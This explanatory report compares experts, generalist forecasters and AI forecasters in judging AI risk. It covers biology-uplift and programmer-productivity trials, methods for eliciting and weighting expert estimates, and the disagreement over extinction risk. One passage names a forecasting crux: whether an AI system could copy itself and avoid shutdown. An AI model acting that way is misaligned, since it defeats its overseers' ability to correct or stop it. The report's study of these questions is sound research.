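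Forecasters in both surveys also estimated how certain events would change the risk. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living flu virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had strong safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers. In the later survey, the median estimate rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a completion rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. Both groups treated practical help to beginners as an important sign of danger, but one among several.

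### Why high test scores did not mean more help

A written test measures whether a model can answer an expert's question. To benefit from the model in a laboratory, a beginner has to ask the right question, recognize a bad answer and carry out the advice by hand. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, but a beginner asks the right question only 60% of the time and succeeds in carrying out correct advice only half the time. If these steps are independent, the beginner succeeds 27% of the time. Improving the model's accuracy to 99% would raise that to only about 30%. Forecasters could therefore underestimate a model's test score and still overestimate how much it would help a beginner.

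A study of computer-based tasks suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where the two groups were compared. The effect of AI was much larger than in the Active Site trial, but the two studies used different people and problems, so physical work may not explain the whole difference.

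The beginners also didn't use the models as well as they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that AI working alone often did better than beginners using AI, so people were sometimes ignoring good answers or replacing them with worse ones. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. Righetti argues in the METR essay that trials might therefore underestimate the danger, since people will learn to use AI better. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more, or who uploaded more pictures, did better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check. The models also gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

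Using AI made participants less optimistic about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing. The virologists and superforecasters, like the internet-only group, had to imagine doing these tasks with AI.

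### Programmers who thought AI had saved them time

Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help skilled people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks from their normal work between February and June 2025. The programmers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, and the tasks took about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. How much AI speeds up programming matters for safety because faster programming could let AI companies build more powerful systems sooner.

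METR asked the programmers, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the effect. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, their average forecasts imply these times with it:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
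| Measured result | 119 minutes |

In METR's trial, AI made the programmers 19% slower, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The economists and machine-learning experts had expected it to save almost 40% of the time, even though METR gave them details of the trial and paid them more for accurate forecasts. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were no more accurate as a group than the economists.

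The outside experts may have relied on the wrong past cases. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts fall about halfway between those results. But the earlier experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a simple program from scratch, while METR's programmers were changing large, old projects they knew very well. A forecast based on artificial tasks would therefore have been misleading, although nobody recorded how the experts reached their numbers.

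The programmers had the most relevant knowledge, and their forecasts were the closest. They were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the time they predicted and the time they took. Yet they were wrong about whether AI would help, and after months of using it they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. A programmer never sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, so experience alone gives no reliable feedback. Some said using AI took less effort, which could make the work seem faster than it was.

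The trial had only 16 programmers, so it could not show how AI affects programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues warn against reading it that way. AI might have helped the same people on a new project or with code they didn't know. The researchers attribute the slowdown partly to the programmers' familiarity with their code, which left the AI little to add, and partly to the AI's unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

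### What has changed with newer models

By early 2026, AI was probably making programmers faster, but the effect had become harder to measure. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving 20% overall. If programmers hold back half of those 40, the trial will show a saving of only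 12.5%. METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured.

People may overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI may encourage people to do quick tasks that aren't worth much. METR doubts these numbers because the programmers in its first trial overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have learned from the earlier mistake or overcorrected for it.

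Other methods give a wide range of answers. METR (2026) also had an AI model read transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding tool and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher responsible regards these as an upper limit on the real productivity gain. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

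A forecast that AI would save programmers almost 40% of their time was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but may not be wrong for those of 2026. The 2025 result was correct, but the technology was about to change, and anyone who used that result to predict the following year would probably have underestimated the time saved.

The same could happen with the biology trial, which tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site commits to repeating the study as AI advances. After learning the first results, forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that would be about five successes in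 2026 and eight or nine in 2030, compared with four in 2025. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in 2025, and their new forecasts may be too low.

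## How to staff an AI safety evaluation or risk assessment

Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous involves working out how it could cause harm, designing and running tests, interpreting the results and estimating the risk. Few people are good at all of these. In the Active Site trial, virologists knew the laboratory work well but greatly overestimated how many beginners could do it. A team can still use what such specialists know if it divides up the work and combines everyone's estimates by a rule it chose in advance.

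### Who should do which job

Domain experts are the best people to describe how harm could happen, because that takes explanation more than prediction. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who reports that Dominic Cummings, a senior adviser to the British prime minister, said during the pandemic that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on rather than forecasts. These explanations made it easier to see what the government could do. A virologist can similarly tell a company which step in making a virus stops most people, and therefore what its AI model must not explain.

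Experts should also design the test tasks and interpret the results. Luca Righetti points out in his February 2026 essay for METR that somebody has to read hundreds of pages to find where the AI gave wrong advice, and that person needs to know the right answer. The team should also ask people who learned a task recently, such as junior technicians, how hard it will be for beginners. Hinds found that people with intermediate experience predicted novices' performance better than experts did.

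Generalist forecasters and statisticians should turn these descriptions into probabilities, ideally before the team settles on a design. Active Site's designers assumed that AI would raise the completion rate by about 22 percentage points, while the superforecasters' median forecasts implied an increase of 8 points. To have the same 90% chance of detecting that smaller difference, the trial would have needed more than 500 participants instead of about 150. Active Site might not have been able to afford that many, but it would have known in advance that its main comparison could easily be inconclusive.

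Operations staff run the study, and Righetti considers them harder to find than funding. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, piloting laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Righetti helped run the trial and his essay advertises jobs at Active Site, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he also knows better than most people what delayed the work.

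Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, to check the quicker tests that companies can do before each release. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap, and several companies could share the expense. The plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

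Several organizations outside the AI companies already do some of this work. Sarma and colleagues list METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and their own employer, RAND, along with two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They recommend expanding the capacity for this work outside the companies and keeping forecasters independent of the organizations whose future they predict.

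Some people can do two of these jobs. The Institute for Progress article describes a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experts with forecasting experience did best. These experts had all volunteered to make forecasts, so they may not be typical. Still, teaching forecasting to a specialist is probably easier than teaching virology to a forecaster.

### Collecting the estimates

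Suppose Active Site repeats its trial with a new model, and the developer wants a forecast of the result. The panel first needs a question whose answer nobody can dispute afterward, such as "What percentage of beginners with the model will complete all three core tasks within eight weeks?" A question like "Will the model give beginners meaningful help?" is too vague.

Before any discussion, someone should write down a base rate and a trend. The base rate is the roughly 5% of people with access to AI who completed the tasks in the 2025 trial. One trial can't show a trend in completion rates, so the trend has to come from related data, such as how fast AI scores on biology tests are rising. The panel can start from these numbers, and the organizers can later check whether the panel's forecasts improved on them.

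Panel members then make their first estimates privately. Researchers who study AI-assisted cybercrime do this with a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). In one such study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest hacking task that an imaginary AI model could solve, then estimated the chance that a group using the model would succeed in developing malware. Repeating this with harder tasks gave the researchers a way to convert a model's test scores into estimates of real-world risk.

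A detailed risk model can require many estimates from each expert. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies has ten risk factors, and experts had to judge each one at five levels of AI ability. For each of these 50 combinations, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. An organization with only a week should choose the few factors that matter most.

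Next, a facilitator shares everyone's numbers and reasons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests concentrating the discussion on the estimates where experts disagree most. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus. Each member then makes a second estimate, which stays anonymous so that junior members can disagree with senior ones without being identified.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in the IARPA geopolitical tournament, with 150 participants in groups of about ten (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). Most participants' forecasts were more accurate after discussion. But no comparison group answered twice without talking in between, so a second try alone might have helped just as much. People who posted more comments and read more of the shared material were also more accurate, though they may just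 have been more motivated. Discussion also made people more confident, but confidence was not reliably linked to accuracy, so a panel that gives narrower ranges in the second round may not know any more than it did in the first.

Finally, the organizers combine the second estimates and keep all the numbers to score later. They will probably never be able to score an estimate of a rare catastrophe, so they should also ask related questions that will soon have answers, such as what the next trial will find. A panel that does badly on these questions deserves less trust on the catastrophe. Doing well is weaker evidence, because predicting a trial is different from predicting what a skilled attacker will do.

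### Nine specialists and three generalists

Suppose the panel has nine virologists, whose estimates of the completion rate average 30%, and three generalist forecasters, whose estimates average 10%. The average of all 12 estimates is 25%. If the organizers instead average each group separately and then average the two results, they get 20%, because this method gives each generalist three times as much weight as each virologist.

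The better method depends on how much error the members of each group share. Suppose every estimate contains a personal error with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each group may also have a shared error, unrelated to the other group's. The error formula for averages then gives these expected squared errors (lower is better):

| Standard deviation of the shared error | Plain average of 12 people | Average of the two group averages |
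|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 12 | 16 |
| 10 points in both groups | 74.5 | 66 |
| Virologists 15, generalists 5 | 140.1 | 78.5 |
| Virologists 5, generalists 15 | 40.1 | 78.5 |

The plain average is better when nobody shares an error, because each person then adds equally useful information. It is also better when the virologists' shared error is much smaller than the generalists', as it might be when the question is whether a published procedure works. Averaging within each group first is better when each group has a shared error of about the same size, and much better when the virologists' shared error is larger.

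If the two groups are equally accurate, averaging each group separately is better whenever the correlation between errors within a group is above about 0.18. Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 in his expert panels, so averaging separately is a sensible default unless there is good reason to think one group knows more. Neither method removes an error that both groups share, such as expecting AI to help beginners more than it does.

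A median of all 12 estimates would give the generalists little influence. If all three gave lower numbers than every virologist, the median would fall between the third- and fourth-lowest virologists' estimates, however low the generalists' estimates were. The organizers could avoid this by taking a median within each group and averaging the two medians.

The people running the assessment should choose how to combine the estimates before they see any, or they may choose the method that gives the answer they prefer. They should also report each group's average. A decision-maker who sees only "20%" won't know that the virologists averaged 30% and the forecasters 10%, and may not ask why they differ.

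### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Cooke's method, known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts give a low, middle and high value for each test question, as they do for the questions the client cares about.

The method scores each expert on statistical accuracy (Cooke's measure of calibration) and information (which is higher for narrower ranges). It drops anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to the product of their two scores. In this invented example, three experts each answer ten test questions. Their misses are split as evenly as possible between too high and too low, and the cutoff is low enough to keep all three.

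| Truth outside the expert's 90% range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 55% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 42% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 3% |

The last expert's ranges are three times as informative as the first's but get almost no weight, because they miss half the time. Statistical accuracy can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information varies much less, so overconfident experts can't make up for their misses by giving narrow ranges. Ten questions is a small test, though, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time by chance.

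Experts' judgments often need correcting for overconfidence. *Expert Elicitation*, a review of 33 studies that used the classical model, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Researchers test whether the weights help by setting them using some of the test questions and checking how well the weighted forecast does on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that the weighted forecast beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that it did so in 42 of a larger set of 49 studies that included those 33.

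"Won" here means a higher product of statistical accuracy and information. In the 49 studies, the weighted forecasts had narrower ranges than the equally weighted ones but were slightly less statistically accurate, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Both scores are close to the 0.5 that a perfect forecaster would average. The advantage of weighting is less clear for a company trying to learn how bad things could get, because it may care more about whether the ranges contain the truth than about how narrow they are.

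Much of the improvement in best guesses comes from pooling the experts' probability distributions. When Cooke and colleagues pooled them with equal weights, the typical error was about 32% lower than when they averaged the experts' middle values. Performance weights brought the reduction to about 39%. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but the middle of the pooled distribution was close to 200 with or without performance weights.

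Other researchers have been less impressed by performance weighting. Robert Clemen tested 14 early studies and found that it did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that this method is unfair to performance weights.

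They illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is a correct 50%. If the researchers remove one tail, the first expert has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the removed toss only a 32% chance of being tails, which it was. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction. Colson and Cooke instead set aside a fifth of the questions at a time, which leaves enough to set fairly stable weights but doesn't eliminate the problem.

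Critics also argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed far more than the shuffled ones, so luck on individual questions can't explain all the differences. But Cooke invented the method, and he and his collaborators produced most of the evidence for it. In the IARPA tournament, Hanea and colleagues found only a slight improvement from his weights, too small to rule out chance.

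For AI risk, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. The organizers could use unpublished results, such as how many participants in a recent trial completed each step. An expert who predicts these well may still be poor at judging how likely a terrorist group is to attempt an attack, and the results go out of date as models improve. The safest use of test questions is to identify badly overconfident members and to calculate a weighted forecast alongside an unweighted one. If the two differ greatly, the organizers should find out which experts cause the difference before relying on either.

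### AI forecasters as panel members

AI systems could make this process much faster. According to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a three-round human study usually takes three to four months, far longer than companies usually have before a release. Lorenz and Fritz gave an AI model five expert roles and had each one estimate how well an AI agent would do on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points with the two leading models they tested, compared with 12 to 20 points from predicting the other agents' average.

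However, the AI panelists judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. On one set of tasks, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every other agent the panel had seen, which is the situation a developer faces when assessing its most capable model yet.

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI has nearly caught up with the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, competed against a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now considers AI and the best people close. De Neufville works with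 an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

One of the main objections to the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity is that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem. Good Judgment also objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that AI systems may be copying the prediction-market prices they receive with some questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

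*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the institute's data, found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market price they had been given. None clearly did better, although the best AI system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price, on a scale where higher is better, and would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Without the price, they scored 51.5, hardly better than the 50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. These models lacked the search tools that the best systems use, but the result still matters for safety work because there is seldom a market price for the chance that an unreleased model will help somebody make a weapon.

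Most safety questions are also conditional. For example, how likely is an attack if a company releases a model with certain safeguards? About a year before Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

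A correct answer to a conditional question can also mislead. Companies may put the strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models, so models with strong safeguards could be involved in more attacks even if the safeguards work. A company wants to know how the risk would change if it added safeguards to the same model, but nobody can observe both outcomes. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy computer game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

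AI forecasts can also contradict one another. Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that a safeguard fails, a 30% chance of harm if it fails, and a 1% chance of harm if it holds. The overall chance of harm must then be 3.9%. If its direct estimate of that chance is 8%, at least one of its numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a 4.5-fold difference across seven leading models in how well their answers followed this rule, and persistent violations were a sign of inaccurate forecasts.

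*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures contradictions in a model's probabilities by how much money someone betting on them would be certain to lose. If a model gives a stock a 60% chance of rising and a 50% chance of not rising, the bettor would pay 60 cents and 50 cents for bets that each pay a dollar. Only one bet can win, so the bettor is certain to lose 10 cents. In the paper's tests on stock returns, contradictions increased when events had more complicated logical connections, and irrelevant details could make them ten times worse. A model of how an attack might unfold has many such connections, so the organizers should check that the language model's probabilities are consistent. They should also check the human panelists' probabilities, since Tetlock's foxes gave a set of scenarios probabilities that added up to more than 2.

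Adding more AI systems can make a panel worse. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while the team of ten was almost level with them. Several copies of one model playing different roles may also share most of their errors. Treating a few good AI systems as a separate group is therefore better than counting each as another panel member. Bright Line Watch, a democracy-research group, similarly shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side.

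The developer's own AI should not be the only AI on the panel, because its training may have made it too favorable to the company. Testing the questions on AI before the human experts see them is cheap and fairly safe. When Lorenz and Fritz's AI panels disagreed with human experts about ransomware, the AI's written reasons showed that one question was ambiguous. The researchers reworded it and ran the AI panels again. Repeating the exercise with people would have been slow and expensive.

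### Could generalists miss a new danger?

The most serious objection to putting generalists on a panel is that they may not know enough to notice a new danger. The Institute for Progress article concedes that in a highly technical field, untrained people may not even understand the question. Generalists can also lack information. From early December 2021, US intelligence officials warned of a notable, and later very high, risk that Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters didn't put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February, and days before the battle of Kyiv they gave Russian troops only a 15% chance of entering the city.

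Experts can miss new dangers too. An anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19, while many public health experts were playing down the risk. In early 2025, most biology and biosecurity experts didn't realize that AI could already match a top team of virologists on a written test. To spot a new biological danger from AI, a team needs people who follow AI models closely as well as people who know biology.

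Much of the objection no longer applies if the work is divided so that specialists choose which dangers the panel considers. They can list dangers privately before any discussion, and the panel should estimate the probability of each one for which a specialist can describe a plausible path to harm. The generalists then read the specialists' reasons before making their final estimates.

Suppose one virologist on a panel of 12 notices a new way to misuse a model and puts the chance of serious harm at 40%, but the other 11 aren't convinced and still say 2%. The median is 2% and the average is about 5%, so either number could hide a correct warning. Hanea and colleagues recommend keeping the individual estimates for this reason. The organizers should show the decision-maker the virologist's number and reasoning and, if possible, run a small, safe experiment on the step the others doubt. That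 would cost far less than a full trial and could show within days whether the virologist is right.

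## How far to trust insiders on catastrophic risk

No experiment can settle whether AI will cause human extinction, the way a small one might show whether the lone virologist on that panel is right, so anyone who has to act on the question must decide whose judgment to trust. The people who know the technology best disagree with the most accurate forecasters, and with one another.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the long-range results of the 2022 tournament. A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

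| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts put the risk of catastrophe at about twice the superforecasters' estimate and the risk of extinction at six times their estimate, so much of the disagreement is about whether a disaster would kill everyone. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI. The ratio was much larger for engineered pathogens, about 100 to 1, although only seven biology experts completed the final survey.

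The biology experts' forecasts also don't fit together well. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they gave an engineered pathogen a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.8%. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts may expect the danger to come later, or by a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have judged the overall risk without connecting it to particular events.

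People find very low probabilities hard to express. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, since the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could account for an eightfold gap.

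By 2026, superforecasters no longer always gave the lower estimate. In a survey that May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. The experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Their estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which most experts have underestimated.

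### Why argument changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament's discussions changed few minds because participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both findings fit this explanation, but they don't show that the worried participants were wrong, since someone can believe without contradiction that AI will do little harm by 2030 and a great deal by 2070.

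The institute then tried a more intensive approach, an eight-week project in 2023 that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It involved 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that pays unusual attention to catastrophic risks. The researchers chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them is wider than the usual gap between experts and generalists.

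At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

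Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

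A question can matter a great deal to someone and still have a small expected effect. In one of the researchers' examples, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average is still 25%, as it must be for anyone whose beliefs are consistent. The most likely result is a small rise, which would take this person further from the skeptics.

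Timing accounted for much more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics didn't expect that until 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

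The groups also started from different worldviews. Skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both groups took an outside view, but they relied on different past cases, and nobody has a rule for choosing between them.

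Concerned participants also had more faith in theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, someone who gives each a 72.5% chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Someone who gives each a 26% chance would put it at 0.12%. Two people who disagree moderately at every step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150.

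One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people trust their peers to notice new evidence. This trust is reasonable, but it makes agreement within each group weaker evidence.

Scholars who work with their opponents on ordinary research questions don't often settle their differences either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects reported that their beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could at least run a study together and look at the results.

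### Accurate forecasters don't share a view of the risk

So far, the people who best predicted the past few years don't agree about 2100. If they did, that would be a good reason to adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

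A weak link could still exist, because even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and 38 questions are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. But neither side's record can currently settle the argument. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and Williams calls it an open question whether that skill carries over to long-range ones. The AI experts can point to better forecasts of AI progress, but those don't show that they can predict whether AI will kill people.

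Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against forecasting skill when predicting AGI. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

The institute is also testing whether people who are good at predicting one another's forecasts are more reliable. In the tournament, those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, which slightly favors the skeptics. But people with ordinary opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, and ordinary opinions about an unprecedented technology could be wrong.

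More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1. But it would be evidence mainly about the speed of progress, and the two sides of the collaboration disagreed far more about what happens after AI becomes powerful.

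### What insiders know and what may bias them

Many AI experts don't work at the companies that build the most advanced systems. Insiders at those companies use new models months before anyone else and see failures that the company fixes before release. They may also know which safety tests the company cut short and whether managers listened to objections.

Insiders' fears about AI became a major public issue in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and that chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. The article appeared in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on these risks. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies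 are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time key people still employed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing toward catastrophe. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm across the industry.

These people had something to lose by resigning or by criticizing an employer who still pays them, so they are probably sincere. The risk they took is weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who study the same models and talk every day are likely to share errors as well as information. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) drew the more limited conclusion that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

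Insiders also have reasons to misjudge or misstate a danger, and nearly all of these reasons can work in either direction:

| Influence | Why insiders might understate danger | Why insiders might overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Restrictions on the product would lower the value of their shares | A frightening product sounds powerful, and a safety team needs a budget |
| Selection | People who find the danger unacceptable refuse the job or quit | Worried people apply for safety jobs |
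| Loyalty | Speaking up could hurt colleagues | People who have left may want to justify leaving |
| Lack of feedback | Years without a disaster feel like proof of safety | A warning about the distant future can't fail soon |

An insider's estimate is hard to correct for bias because their job can push it in either direction. If an insider puts the risk at 10%, somebody who suspects alarmism might divide it by three, to about 3%, while somebody who suspects loyalty to the company might triple it to 30%. Without evidence about which influence is stronger in that person's job, neither correction is better than leaving the number alone.

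Selection affected who took part in the tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual even among experts.

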